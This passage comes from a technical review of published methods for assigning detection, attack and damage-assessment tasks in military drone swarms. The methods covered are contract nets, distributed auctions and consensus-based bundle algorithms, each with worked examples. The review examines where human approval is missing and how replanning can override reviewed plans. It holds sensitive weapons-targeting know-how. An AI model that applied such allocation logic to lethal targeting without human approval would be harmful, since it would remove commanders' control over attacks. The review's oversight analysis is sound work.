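Qin and colleagues mainly add tasks to drones that have room for them. Zhang, Liu and Wu, from the National University of Defense Technology and Central South University, both in Changsha, start from a finished plan in which drones may have no room left. Their "hybrid" contract net has three ways of changing it:

| Contract | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
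| Buy-sell | One drone passes a task to another | A has tasks 1, 3 and 4, and B has 2 and 5. An obstacle blocks A's way to task 4, so B takes it. |
| Swap | Two drones exchange tasks | A is full with tasks 1 and 3. B has task 2 and finds task 4, which suits A better. A takes 4 and gives 3 to B. |
| Replacement | A drone drops a task in favour of a more rewarding one | A gives up a low-value task to make room for an urgent one. |

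In a buy-sell contract, each bidder calculates how much its plan would gain from the extra task, and the highest bidder wins. The score combines profit, speed of allocation and an even workload, with weights that add to 1. Profit is the task's reward minus penalties for distance and risk. The paper takes the rewards as given. It presents the method as a tool for disaster relief, although the risk penalty includes discovery by "hostile weapon threats".

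The replacement contract matters most to someone who has approved the original plan, because it removes a task from the plan, while buy-sell and swap contracts change which drone does a task. In the test of this contract, a drone had three tasks with a total reward of 202. When an urgent task worth 88 appeared, the drone dropped a task worth 18 to take it, which raised its total to 272. None of the three drones' new plans includes the dropped task. The calculation took half a millisecond, and the method has no step for telling whoever wanted the dropped task done.

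As printed, the paper's test of a drone failure does not establish that two drones could have done the work of three. When one of the three drones breaks down, the other two take over its three tasks, and the total reward stays at 801. But the published plan gives one of them six tasks on a 235 km route, which exceeds the paper's limits of five tasks and 200 km per drone.

The announcer is always a drone, specifically the one with the most spare capacity, even when another drone found the task. Zhang, Liu and Wu write that a failed drone's tasks "return to the planning center", which may imply a role for people, but they do not describe this centre or give it a decision to make. In the simulation, the tasks go straight to auction. They also assume that every bid is honest and that no message gets lost.

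#### The two-stage variant

Wang, Lv and Yan, two of whom work at the Naval University of Engineering in Wuhan, argue that Qin and colleagues' method slows down with many tasks because it assigns them one by one. They also argue that the hybrid method wastes effort on combinations that turn out to be infeasible.

Their own design handles reconnaissance by drones launched from ships. The first stage assigns targets without a time window, and the second assigns those with one, starting with the earliest deadline. This order makes it less likely that a late insertion will cause a drone to miss a deadline. The drone nearest the centre of the formation announces the targets, and this role passes to another drone as positions change. When the announcer offers a single target, it calculates its own cost and sends that with the announcement. Drones that can't beat that cost don't bid, which reduces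 the number of messages. When the announcer offers several targets at once, it collects distances from all the drones and lets the drone nearest each target try it first.

Tasks can be reassigned when a drone is lost, a new target appears, a target moves or its time window changes. In one test with six drones in flight and twenty targets, one drone is lost with three targets still to visit. A second drone takes one of them and a third takes the other two, and all the time windows are still met.

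The design assigns no values to targets. Plans are better the earlier they finish and the shorter their average flight time, and the constraints require exactly one drone to visit each target. If the drones can't find a feasible place for a target, the algorithm reports a failure rather than weighing that target against another.

Early-warning aircraft or ships send these drones new targets, and the drones' video supports decisions at a command centre. People may therefore supply the targets and use the images, but a drone still announces the tasks for bidding, and the new plan takes effect without going back to the command centre. Since these drones only observe, a wrongly awarded task wastes a flight but does not start an attack.

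### When the commander may be out of reach

The designs above don't consult a commander, though one might still be available. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2025), from the *Journal of Electronics and Information Technology*, starts from the possibility that fighting has disrupted the command structure. Its "combat units" must form groups and divide the tasks among themselves. The abstract does not restrict the method to drones, so some bidders could be crewed vehicles.

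Before any bidding, a clustering program sorts the units by position into two groups, then three, and so on, measuring how tightly the units fit each time. It keeps the number of groups at which the benefit of adding another drops most sharply. The groups then bid for tasks using ratings for attack, defence and value. In a second layer of bidding, the units within each group compete for its tasks, with an adjustment that spreads the load. A further round offers unassigned tasks again and exchanges those whose net benefit is negative.

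The published example has twelve units and twenty tasks, each with a value and a priority from 1 to 10. Over six experiments, the two-layer method scored 2,183 on average, against 1,695 for an ordinary single-layer contract net. Its lead ranged from 4 to 47 per cent. The score adds up task benefits as the design defines them, so it is weak evidence of whether a commander would have preferred the result.

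This is a stronger case for reallocating tasks without a person than speed alone, because a plan that must wait for an unreachable commander may never change. But it applies only when damage cuts off the commander and leaves the units able to communicate with each other, since two layers of bidding need a working network. A network good enough for that might also reach a surviving headquarters. The abstract does not cover intermittent links, or whether a commander who regains contact can cancel an award.

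Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Reallocation Method for Unmanned Swarm Under Adversarial Conditions*, combine the contract net with the Hungarian algorithm to reassign the tasks of drones that the enemy has destroyed. Their abstract doesn't explain how the two fit together, but one likely reason for combining them is that an announcer awarding targets one at a time can miss the best plan. If it first collects every drone's bid for every target, the Hungarian algorithm, which is exact, can find that plan.

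The abstract reports that when the swarm loses one drone, the average completion rate of reallocation rises from 87 to 100 per cent. This rate appears to count targets that were assigned a new drone, not attacks that succeeded, so at 87 per cent roughly one target in eight went without a replacement. The abstract also describes the method as coping "stably" with several losses, but gives no figure for them. All the results come from simulation.

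A completion rate can also penalise designs that involve a commander. A design that referred doubtful targets to an officer would leave some unassigned, at least for a while, and so score below 100 per cent. The abstract does not identify the task announcer or mention an officer.

### The six questions

| Question | Qin and colleagues | Zhang, Liu and Wu | Wang, Lv and Yan | *Autonomous Teaming* | Zhang, Yang and colleagues |
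|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | Early information of unstated origin; the drones add targets | The authors; drones can add urgent tasks | The authors; aircraft or ships add targets | The authors, as an input table | Not stated in the abstract |
| Who sets the target values? | The authors, one value per type of task | The authors, as rewards | Nobody; only time counts | The authors, as an input table | Not stated in the abstract |
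| Where does the computation run? | On the drones by design; on one PC in the tests | On the drones by design; on one PC in the tests | On the drones by design; on one PC in the tests | Among the units by design | Not stated in the abstract |
| Is there an approval step? | None | None | None | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
| Who decides after a change? | A group leader drone, by comparing bids | A drone, by comparing bids | The drone acting as manager | The units, by a second round of bidding | The software, by bids and the Hungarian algorithm |
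| How did the authors test it? | Simulation | Simulation | Simulation | Numerical experiments | Simulation |

A person could approve a task before it is announced or before it is awarded. An officer who approves only the award sees which drone has won, but the swarm has already accepted the object as a target. Approval before the announcement lets the officer decide on the target first, and requires only one decision per new target however many drones bid. When a drone is lost, its targets are already on the list, so the officer would instead need to decide whether they still justify sending another drone.

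## Beihang University's multi-round auction for detection, attack and damage assessment

An auction algorithm assigns tasks through bidding, without an announcer to award them. Each drone bids for the target that offers it the most value, and every bid raises that target's price. The bidding ends when no drone prefers another target at current prices. Dimitri Bertsekas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the method in 1979 for the simple assignment problem.

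*A heterogeneous multi-task assignment algorithm based on multi-round distributed auction* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that runs such an auction three times in a row, once each for detection, attack and damage assessment. Lyu Ye, Zhou Rui and Li Xing work at Beihang University in Beijing, and Liu Zhiheng works at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology. The article lists the fifth author, Di Bin, at Unit 32806 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

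Beihang's journal had published an auction method for drones much earlier, in Liao and Chen's *Dynamic target assignment method based on multi-agent decentralized cooperative auction* (2007). The method decides which drones attack which targets, and Liao and Chen reported that it could return a usable plan within a set limit on time or resources. Di Bin, then at Beihang, added detection and verification with Zhou and Ding in *Distributed coordinated heterogeneous task allocation for unmanned aerial vehicles* (2013). Their model scores these two tasks by the change in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an object is equally likely to be a real target or not, the entropy is 1 bit. An observation that raises the probability to 0.9 cuts the entropy to about 0.47 bits, a gain of about 0.53 bits of information.

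The 2025 design has no such term and scores all three tasks by distance and importance. It does address two problems that earlier work left open. Xu and colleagues wrote that the 2013 method still relied on an auction centre and that their own method did not handle tasks that must be done in order.

### Prices, profits and bids

Let pⱼ be the current price of target j, starting at 0. The profit that drone i would make from target j is Vᵢⱼ − pⱼ, its value to that drone minus its price. A drone without a target bids on the one with the highest profit and raises its price by

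γ = (best profit) − (second-best profit) + ε,

where ε is a small positive constant. Any drone that held the target loses it and has to bid again.

With ε = 0.2, the three drones and three targets of the earlier example need four bids:

| Drone bidding | Its profits from targets 1, 2 and 3 | Target it bids on | Increment | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9, 7, 3 | Target 1 | 9 − 7 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
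| Drone 2 | 5.8, 4, 2 | Target 1 | 5.8 − 4 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Drone 1 | 4.8, 7, 3 | Target 2 | 7 − 4.8 + 0.2 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Drone 3 | 0.8, 3.6, 4 | Target 3 | 4 − 3.6 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

Drone 2 takes target 1 from drone 1 because switching to another target would lose more value for drone 2 than for drone 1. The greedy procedure did not account for this difference. The final prices are 4.2, 2.4 and 0.6, and the plan is optimal, with a total value of 19.

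At those prices drone 1 would make 4.8 from target 1 and only 4.6 from target 2, which it holds. The method allows this gap of 0.2. Bertsekas, in *Auction Algorithms*, calls a bidder "almost happy" if its target is within ε of its best choice, and shows that when all n bidders are almost happy, the total is within nε of the maximum. Here nε is 0.6 and the maximum is 19. Since the benefits are whole numbers, the total must also be 19. Whenever the benefits are whole numbers, any ε below 1/n gives the best plan.

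A larger ε reduces the number of bids but weakens the guarantee. With ε = 3, drone 1's opening bid raises the price of target 1 to 5, so drone 2 takes target 2 instead. Drone 3 takes target 3, and the auction ends after three bids with a plan worth 17.

The constant ε cannot be 0. Suppose three drones each value two targets at 5 and a third at 1. The best and second-best profits are then equal, so without the constant, bids do not raise the price and the drones can keep taking the two good targets from one another forever. With ε = 0.2, the prices climb to about 4 in some twenty bids, and the remaining drone takes the third target. Bertsekas suggests starting with a large constant and rerunning the auction with smaller ones, each time from the prices already reached. His *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (2023) further refines this remedy for what he calls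 price wars.

Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off between total benefit and bidding rounds for 20 drones and 60 tasks, with benefits between 0 and 20. A constant below about 0.08 gave practically the best total but took nearly 90 rounds, while one between 1 and 1.5 took about 20 rounds and lost at most 2 per cent.

The benefits and the constant determine the final prices, so nobody has to set them. If drone 3 is missing, the auction stops after the third bid in the table, with target 3 still priced at 0 because no drone has bid on it.

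### Sharing prices without a centre

The run above assumes that every drone sees the latest prices. Zavlanos, Spesivtsev and Pappas (2008), in *A Distributed Auction Algorithm for the Assignment Problem*, removed that assumption, and Lyu and colleagues build on their version. Each drone keeps its own table of prices and highest bidders. It repeats three steps:

1. It collects the tables of its neighbours, meaning the drones within direct radio contact, and for each target keeps the highest price and the name of the bidder who offered it. If two bidders offered the same price, the one with the higher number wins.
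2. If another drone has outbid it, it chooses a new target by profit and raises that target's price in its own table.
3. It checks whether its table has changed. After enough checks in a row without a change, it stops.

The first step is called maximum consensus. Prices only go up, so the highest price for a target is also the current one, and drones in a connected network copy it from one another until all of them have it.

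In a variant of the three-drone example, drones 1 and 3 can communicate only through drone 2. All three open at once, with drone 1 bidding 2.2 for target 1, drone 2 bidding 4.2 for target 1, and drone 3 bidding 1.2 for target 2. At the first exchange, drone 1 receives drone 2's higher bid. It has not received drone 3's bid, so it bids 2.4 for target 2 as if that target were free. Drones 1 and 3 now both have target 2 in their tables. The 2.4 bid reaches drone 2 at the second exchange and drone 3 at the third, when drone 3 gives up target 2 and moves to target 3. The final prices and plan are the same as before.

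If drone 3 had stopped after one check without a change, it would have flown to target 2 along with drone 1, leaving target 3 uncovered. Lyu and colleagues therefore require at least as many unchanged checks as the largest number of hops between any two drones, which is two in this example. They recommend more when messages may arrive late.

The same delay affects anyone supervising the swarm. Between the first and third exchanges, an operator in contact only with drone 3 would have seen a plan that drone 1 had already overturned. A person can reliably review a distributed plan only after the bidding has settled.

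Lyu and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of iterations:

D × (m − 1) × (largest spread of one drone's values ÷ ε, rounded up),

where D is the largest number of hops and m the number of drones. For the three drones in a line this comes to 2 × 2 × 30 = 120, far more than the example needed. The formula is useful mainly for its warning that a thinly connected network, a small constant or a wide range of values can all lengthen the auction.

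### Three rounds and the agreement between them

Each target in the 2025 design has three tasks, and each drone has a yes-or-no entry for each kind of task it can do. The planner has to

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ δⱼ(k) Vᵢⱼᵏ xᵢⱼᵏ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼᵏ ≤ Uᵢᵏ for every drone i and every kind of task k.

The index k stands for detection, attack or assessment, and xᵢⱼᵏ is 1 if drone i does task k at target j. Uᵢᵏ is 1 if drone i can do that kind of task and 0 otherwise. A drone can therefore take at most one target for each kind of task, whereas CBBA lets it build an ordered list of several. The factor δⱼ(k) links the rounds because, for attack and assessment, it is 1 only if the preceding task at that target has been allocated.

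The drones auction the detection tasks first. Before the attack auction, they agree on which targets are eligible. To do this, each drone marks the target it won with a 1, and the marks spread by the same maximum rule as the prices, so a 1 from any drone becomes a 1 in every table. The drones also agree on the lowest value any of them assigns to an eligible target. They then lower the values of all other targets to just below this minimum, which turns those targets into placeholders that no drone will choose while an eligible target is worth bidding for. The procedure repeats before the assessment auction.

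Placeholders also stop drones from outbidding each other indefinitely when there are more drones than targets. Suppose the example loses target 3 but keeps all three drones. The lowest real value is 4, and the article's rule (that value, minus ε, minus the placeholder's number in the list) gives a placeholder numbered 3 a value of 0.8. After six bids, drone 1 has target 1, drone 3 has target 2, and drone 2 has the placeholder, so it stays idle. The total value is 15, the most that two targets can yield. A much lower placeholder value would also work, but prices would have to rise further before a drone gave up on the real targets.

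#### How the rounds interact

Auctioning the rounds separately can produce a poor plan overall, because the position of a detecting drone can determine which target another drone attacks. Suppose one drone can only detect and another can only attack. Target A is 10 km from the detecting drone and 50 km from the attacking drone, while target B is 12 km from the first and 20 km from the second. The detection auction picks A because it is 2 km nearer, and only A is then eligible for attack. The drones fly 60 km in total, whereas choosing B would have taken 32 km. Lyu and colleagues say that their method makes the total journey as short as possible, but this can hold only within each round.

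#### How the values work

A drone's value for a target is

Vᵢⱼ = (−distance)^λ₁ × (1/grade)^λ₂, with λ₁ + λ₂ = 1,

where the grade (1, 2, 3 and so on) stands for the target's importance. This formula has a flaw as printed, because a fractional power of a negative number is not generally a real number. The minus sign presumably belongs in front of the whole product. In that case, with both exponents at 0.5, a target 64 km away has a value of −8 if its grade is 1 and −4 if its grade is 4. The drone prefers −4, so higher grades attract more drones.

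That is sensible if grade 4 means "very important", but the article does not state which way the scale runs. Many people would read grade 1 as top priority, and dividing by the grade suggests that the formula's designers did too. An officer who took grade 1 to be the highest would send the drones to the least important targets first, and the algorithm has no check that would catch the mistake.

Because the values are negative, the formula to be maximized would, taken literally, be highest if the drones did nothing. In the auction, however, a capable drone always takes a real target if one is available, because placeholders rank below all real targets. The values therefore serve only to rank targets, and a low value can spare a target only when drones are scarce. In Qin and colleagues' contract net, a drone does not bid if its bid would be negative, so a low value can be enough to spare a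 target.

### What the simulations found

The two main tests use eight drones with different abilities. The drones form a chain in which each communicates only with the next, the weakest network that still connects them all.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 6 |
| Drones able to detect, attack and assess | 6, 6 and 3 | 7, 5 and 2 |
| Targets assigned a detection task | 6 | 6 |
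| Targets assigned an attack | 6 | 5 |
| Targets assigned a damage assessment | 3 | 2 |

The number of drones capable of each task determines how many are assigned to it, except in the detection round of the second test, where seven capable drones compete for six targets. In the first test, six targets received a detecting drone and all six also received an attacking one, while the other four received nothing. The article attributes the gaps to the order of tasks and to the shortage of capable drones, which favours nearby targets.

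The same drone often does several tasks at one target. In the first test, a single drone handles both detection and attack at four of the six attacked targets. This follows from the scoring, because a drone close enough to win a target in one round is just as close in the next. In the second test, drone 1 detects, attacks and assesses target 2 by itself. The model has no rule that gives these tasks to different drones, so it does not ensure an independent look at the target before or after the attack.

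According to the abstract, the method gives priority to important targets when resources are limited, but the tests provide no evidence for this. All ten targets in the first test have equal importance, and the article reports no difference in importance for the second. Each test is also a single worked case, with no comparison against another algorithm or the best possible plan. Xu and colleagues did compare their own auction with Lingo, a commercial optimization program. With 50 drones and 500 tasks, the auction came within 1 per cent of Lingo's total and took 14 seconds, compared with 82 for Lingo.

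#### The delay test

A separate test has five drones, five targets and no limits on ability. The program activates one randomly chosen drone at a time to imitate drones that compute and communicate at different times. A drone stops once its table has stayed unchanged for a required number of checks, which equals η, the setting under test, times a measure of the network's width.

Lyu and colleagues ran the test ten times at each of five values of η. At η = 2, every run gave a wrong result. Accuracy rose with η and reached 100 per cent at η = 10. Higher values take longer because each drone has to perform more computations before it can stop.

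All ten runs were correct, but a method that fails in a quarter of cases would still get ten out of ten about once in eighteen attempts. The test also delays messages but never loses them, and the network never splits. Lyu and colleagues expect worse conditions to require a higher η. A drone in flight cannot tell directly how bad conditions are, so someone has to choose η in advance. This engineering choice affects whether two drones arrive at the same target, and it is easy to overlook when listing human inputs.

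### What the gate between detection and attack checks

In Lyu and colleagues' algorithm, the allocation of attack tasks uses no sensor readings, so it does not depend on what detection finds. They write that attack and assessment may proceed only after some drone has *carried out* the preceding task, but in their formula the factor δ becomes 1 once that task has been *allocated*. The procedure for marking targets follows the formula, so a drone marks a target because it won the auction for detecting it.

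The three auctions run one after another, and the program stops when the last is complete, so it can assign all the attacks before any drone has observed anything. The drones are also given every target's position from the start, since the values they use in the auctions depend on distance. A detection task is a visit to an object already on the target list, and the published algorithm has no way to remove the object based on what the visit finds.

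If each detection has a 90 per cent chance of confirming that the object matches the list, the chance of confirming all six targets in a mission like the first test is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. In nearly half of such missions, the plan would include at least one attack on an object that the detecting drone had failed to confirm.

A drone would not necessarily go ahead with the attack. A plan can reserve a drone for an attack that other software, or a person, will release only after seeing the detection result. Planning ahead this way is reasonable because the attacking drone can set off early. But the safeguard would then lie in that later step, which the article does not describe. The gate guarantees only that no target gets an attacking drone without also getting a detecting drone.

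A stricter rule would set δ to 1 only after a positive detection. The attack auction would then have to wait for the detecting drones to arrive and report, and the drones would spend longer in the air. If two of six detections were negative, only four targets would enter the attack auction.

#### Where a person could refuse a target

The pause between auctions would suit an approval step, because the drones are already exchanging marks about which targets are eligible and an officer would add only one yes or no per target. But under the maximum rule, a 1 from any drone overwrites a 0 from anyone else. If an officer joined the network and entered a 0 for target 2, the 1 from the drone that had won target 2 would overwrite it. A refusal would hold only if the drones withheld their marks until approval arrived.

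The same rule, applied to prices, would help the officer. If a ground station entered a price of 1,000 for target 2, that price would spread to every drone, and the drone holding the target would count as outbid and look for another. Target 2 could not then become eligible for attack, because no drone would be assigned to detect it. A faulty drone could remove a target in the same way, so a designer would want to know where the price came from. Lyu and colleagues propose neither mechanism, but their method would need little change to include one.

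### The six questions

| Question | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | The authors, as random positions known from the start |
| Who sets the target values? | A formula, from distance and an importance grade given at the start |
| Where does the computation of the assignment run? | On the drones by design; on simulated drones in the tests |
| Is there an approval step? | None, either between the auctions or after them |
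| Who decides when a new target appears or a drone is lost? | Nobody; the article leaves drones that join or leave to future work |
| How did the authors test it? | Simulation: two worked cases and a delay test |

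## The consensus-based bundle algorithm in Chinese swarm planning

Unlike the Beihang auction, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets a drone bid on several tasks of the same kind while planning a route between them. Choi, Brunet and How introduced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (2009), along with a simpler version for one task per drone. CBBA remains a common starting point. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes it as a cornerstone of the field but says its message traffic can become a bottleneck in large swarms or over low-bandwidth radio links.

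### Building a bundle and giving part of it up

In the first phase, each drone works alone. For every task, it calculates the marginal gain, which is how much its total score would rise if it inserted that task at the best point in its route. It ignores any task for which it knows of a higher bid, adds the remaining task with the largest gain to its bundle, and records that gain as its bid. It repeats this until the bundle is full or there are no more tasks it can win. The bundle lists tasks in the order the drone bid on them, and a separate list, the path, gives the order in which it will fly to them.

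In the second phase, neighbouring drones compare their records of the highest bids and bidders, using timestamps to tell which record is newer. A drone that has lost a task removes it, along with every task it added afterwards. Then the first phase begins again.

A small example shows why the later tasks have to go too. Two drones can take up to two tasks each, with these marginal gains:

| Task | Drone 1, as first task | Drone 1, after A | Drone 2, as first task | Drone 2, after A |
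|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | – | 12 | – |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Task C has an early deadline, which drone 1 mostly misses if it goes to A first. Drone 1 also gains little by doing C after B (3) or B after C (2).

Both drones build the bundle A, B. Drone 1 bids 10 for A and 6 for B, and drone 2 bids 12 for A and 5 for B, so drone 2 wins A and drone 1 wins B. If drone 1 dropped A but kept B, it would bid 3 for C and lose to drone 2's bid of 4. The total would be 7 + 12 + 4 = 23.

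But drone 1 preferred B to C only because it expected to visit A first. Under CBBA it releases B as well and starts again with an empty bundle. It takes C for 8 and bids only 2 for B, which drone 2 wins with 5. The total is now 8 + 12 + 5 = 25, the best possible.

### What the guarantee covers

CBBA produces the same plan as a central program that repeatedly makes whichever assignment adds the most to the total score. This is the greedy procedure from the first example, which had three drones and three targets. With one task per drone, CBBA would therefore score 17 in that example, while the auction scores 19.

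Choi and colleagues proved that the total value of such a plan is at least half the best possible total. Suppose task A is worth 10 if drone 1 does it and 9 if drone 2 does it, task B is worth 9 if drone 1 does it and 0 if drone 2 does it, and each drone can take one task. CBBA gives A to drone 1 for a total of 10, although giving B to drone 1 and A to drone 2 would total 18.

The proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that adding one task to a bundle never makes another task more valuable. Accounting for fuel can break this condition. If two targets are 1 km apart and 50 km from the drone, the drone must fly 50 km to reach the second target directly but only 1 km to reach it from the first. The drones must also know all the tasks when bidding starts and have enough time to exchange messages. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2019)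 gives an upper bound on the number of communication rounds of roughly the number of tasks times the largest number of hops between any two drones.

Choi and colleagues also showed that drones with inconsistent information about the situation still reach a conflict-free plan, meaning that they agree on who does what. But they can agree to send a drone to a target that one of them has misidentified.

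### Zhang and colleagues' planner for changing missions

*UAV Swarm Mission Planning in Dynamic Environment Using Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2020) adapts CBBA to missions against enemy ground radars. Zhang Yaozhong, Feng Wencheng and Shi Guoqing are at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and their co-authors are at Deakin University and the University of Technology Sydney in Australia.

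Each target needs detection, attack and damage assessment, in that order. The drones first bid only on detection tasks. Once they have assigned a target's detection, the program creates an attack task for that target. If one drone cannot complete the attack alone, the program creates another attack task for the remainder. Once the drones have assigned the whole attack, the program creates the assessment task. Each task's time window opens when the preceding task is due to finish and never closes.

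An attack therefore can't start before detection ends. But as in Lyu and colleagues' auction, the drones can assign the attack before anyone knows what detection found, and a detection that finds no radar still meets the timing requirement.

A drone's score for a task is

r·e^(−λt) − μd,

where r is the task's fixed benefit, t is the delay after its time window opens, d is the distance flown from the start of the route, and λ and μ are constants. Charging every task for the whole distance from the start is meant to produce the diminishing returns that CBBA needs. In the case of the neighbouring targets, the second would now cost 51 km. Another drone 40 km away would win it, even though the first drone need fly only 1 km more. That makes sense if speed matters most, but it is a costly way to save time.

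The bidding formula that Zhang and colleagues print omits a subtraction. CBBA subtracts the old route's score from the new route's, which lowers the bid for a new task if it delays others. The printed formula includes only the new task's own score. Taken literally, this would always put the new task first on the route, since flying there directly is shortest. However, their text refers to the formula for the total score, so the program may well have done the usual subtraction.

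#### Fewer messages

In ordinary CBBA, neighbouring drones exchange information on all tasks at set times. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each drone adds one task per cycle and immediately sends its neighbours only the bid for that task. A drone that receives a better bid for one of its tasks deletes that task and keeps the rest.

This is safe as long as the drones settle each task before bidding on the next. If a higher bid arrives late, the losing drone may already have added other tasks, assuming it would keep the first. Drone 1 had added B this way, and keeping it after losing A lowered the swarm's score by 2 points.

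#### What the simulations measured

| Test | Drones | Targets | Peak computing time in one simulation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance only | 8 | 50 | 0.011 s |
| All three tasks | 30 | 40 | 0.033 s |
| All three tasks, with new targets | 8 | 32, then 4 more | 0.0125 s at the start; at most 0.0075 s after a new target |

In the first test, Zhang and colleagues call the method fast enough because its peak calculation time is below the simulation step of 0.03 seconds. They say the same of the second test, but its peak is slightly above that step, assuming they left the step unchanged. The difference hardly matters in practice, but all the times come from one desktop computer and exclude radio delay, which is a more serious limit.

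The paper also plots the average number of communication steps the drones need to agree when new tasks appear. Its version of CBBA needs fewer steps than ordinary CBBA at various swarm sizes, although the text doesn't give the numbers. The step count does not show how much data the drones sent or what happens when messages get lost.

In the third test, the drones carry exactly enough resources for all 36 targets, so it does not show which targets the method would abandon if resources ran short.

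Zhang and colleagues mention the loss of drones as a reason to reallocate tasks but give no procedure for doing so. A later paper from the same university, *Heterogeneous Multi-UAV Mission Reallocation Based on Improved Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm*, presents a distributed method for reallocating the mission after a drone is damaged.

### How much of the plan to reopen

Buckman and colleagues compare three ways for drones to respond when a new task appears. With no reset, the drones keep their existing bundles and bid only on the new task. With a full reset, they empty every bundle and start again. With partial replanning, they release only some of their tasks.

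Adding a new task without resetting the existing assignments is quick, because the number of communication rounds depends only on the width of the network. But a drone with a full bundle cannot take the new task, even if it is by far the best placed. A full reset removes that restriction, but the drones must renegotiate every task and may end up with a completely different plan. With 40 tasks and a network five hops wide, a full reset takes on the order of 200 rounds in the worst case, against five with no reset. Releasing eight tasks across the team lowers the worst case to about 40 rounds, provided that the drones had agreed on the old plan before the new task arrived.

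In Buckman and colleagues' method, each drone must release the tasks it added last, which are the ones it bid lowest on. They warn that releasing tasks in another order can prevent the team from reaching a conflict-free plan.

Zhang and colleagues use a different rule when a new target appears. Each drone adds up the winning bids for each target whose detection has not begun, then releases the targets with the lowest totals. A setting ε, between 0 and 1, determines the share released. With 20 such targets and ε = 0.25, five go back into the bidding along with the new one.

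A target's total can be low even if one of its tasks drew a high bid. If one target's bids are 6, 1 and 1 and another's are 5, 5 and 5, Zhang and colleagues' rule reopens bidding on the first target, including the task that drew the 6, and keeps the second target's bids of 5. This departs from the order that Buckman and colleagues require, and Zhang and colleagues support their rule with simulations, not a proof.

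### A reviewed plan can change in flight

In the earlier plan worth 25, drone 1 has task C and drone 2 has tasks A and B. Suppose an officer reviewed all three tasks before take-off. In flight, drone 1 becomes unable to take on a second task, and a new task D appears, worth 9 to drone 2 after A but only 1 to drone 1.

With no reset, both drones are full, so D stays unassigned and the reviewed plan stands. With partial replanning, drone 2 releases B and takes D instead, which raises the total to 8 + 12 + 9 = 29 and leaves B unassigned. The swarm has replaced a task the officer reviewed with one the officer has never seen, using the same bidding rule that produced the original plan.

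A map of routes and assignments doesn't show how the rule might treat new targets or how many existing target assignments it could reopen. The officer would need to know both for it to be fair to say that they approved the rule along with the plan.

Both papers limit changes, but they do so to save time. Buckman and colleagues say that "the team" can choose how many tasks to release, depending on how quickly it must respond and how valuable the new task is. Zhang and colleagues present ε as a trade-off between computing time and plan quality, and they also leave a target alone once its detection has started. Their procedure has no step for reporting a change to an operator or waiting for an answer. Alqefari and Menai (2025) also aim to save time in *A Hybrid Method to Solve the Multi-UAV Dynamic Task Assignment Problem*, by restricting replanning to the drones nearest the event.

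Setting ε to 0 would protect the targets already in the plan from release, but it wouldn't keep new targets out, because Zhang and colleagues' procedure adds every new target to the bidding whatever the value of ε. An officer would need a different limit to control additions. The researchers' program already marks each task as open for bidding, assigned, under way or complete, so a designer could add an "awaiting approval" status and hold new targets there until a person accepted them.

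Reviewing a plan before take-off also requires the plan to be complete by then. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, argue that drones with short-range, intermittent links cannot wait for the whole swarm to agree before moving. In their search-and-rescue method, drones negotiate and carry out tasks at the same time. At a communication range of 250 m, the simulated drones complete about 80 per cent of tasks, roughly seven percentage points more than with CBBA's ordinary rules run in the same way. However, a supervisor may never have a finished plan to inspect.

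### A 2025 version that divides the swarm into clusters

In *A Two-Level Clustered Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm*, Wang, Wang and Ren (2025) change which drones negotiate with each other. They work at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, the PLA Information Support Force Engineering University in Wuhan, and PLA Unit 32008.

If every drone communicates with every other, ten drones have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950. The design reduces this traffic by grouping the drones in two stages before they bid. It first ranks them by how central they are in the radio network and groups them around the central ones, so that messages within a group need few hops. It then divides each group into subgroups of drones that are close together, while spreading resources evenly among the subgroups. Each subgroup runs CBBA internally, and the drones at the centres of the groups coordinate with one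 another to prevent conflicts between groups.

In simulation, the authors report better communication efficiency, total score and running time than ordinary CBBA and three of its variants. The comparison measures how well the drones gather rewards that are inputs to the model.

The abstract describes the central drones as coordinating the clusters and doesn't mention an operator. An operator could supervise the swarm more easily through these few drones, but if approvals passed only through them, losing one could cut off its whole cluster.

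### The six questions

| Question | Zhang and colleagues | Wang, Wang and Ren |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | The authors; new targets join automatically | The model takes a set of tasks as given |
| Who sets the target values? | A formula, from a fixed benefit, delay and distance | The model takes a reward for each drone and task as given |
| Where does the computation of the assignment run? | On the drones by design; on one PC in the tests | On the drones by design, within clusters |
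| Is there an approval step? | None | None in the abstract |
| Who decides when a new target appears or a drone is lost? | The drones, by reopening the lowest-scoring targets; no procedure for a lost drone | Not stated in the abstract |
| How did the authors test it? | Simulation | Simulation |

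## Coalition formation when one target needs several drones

The auction and CBBA designs match each task to a single drone. In *A Survey of UAV Swarm Task Allocation*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2022) criticize traditional methods for assuming that each drone can complete its task alone, when many combat tasks need several drones.

Matching one drone to one task can fail in two ways. A target may need five units of some resource when no drone carries more than three. Splitting the target into smaller tasks helps, but each drone's contribution then depends on which other drones are assigned to the target, as in the weapon-target problem. A target may also need several drones to arrive together, and drones assigned to separate tasks at that target may arrive minutes apart.

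A coalition is a group of drones that carries out a task one drone cannot do alone. In coalition formation, the drones sort themselves into these groups, usually one per target, and some may stay idle.

### Value, contribution and stability

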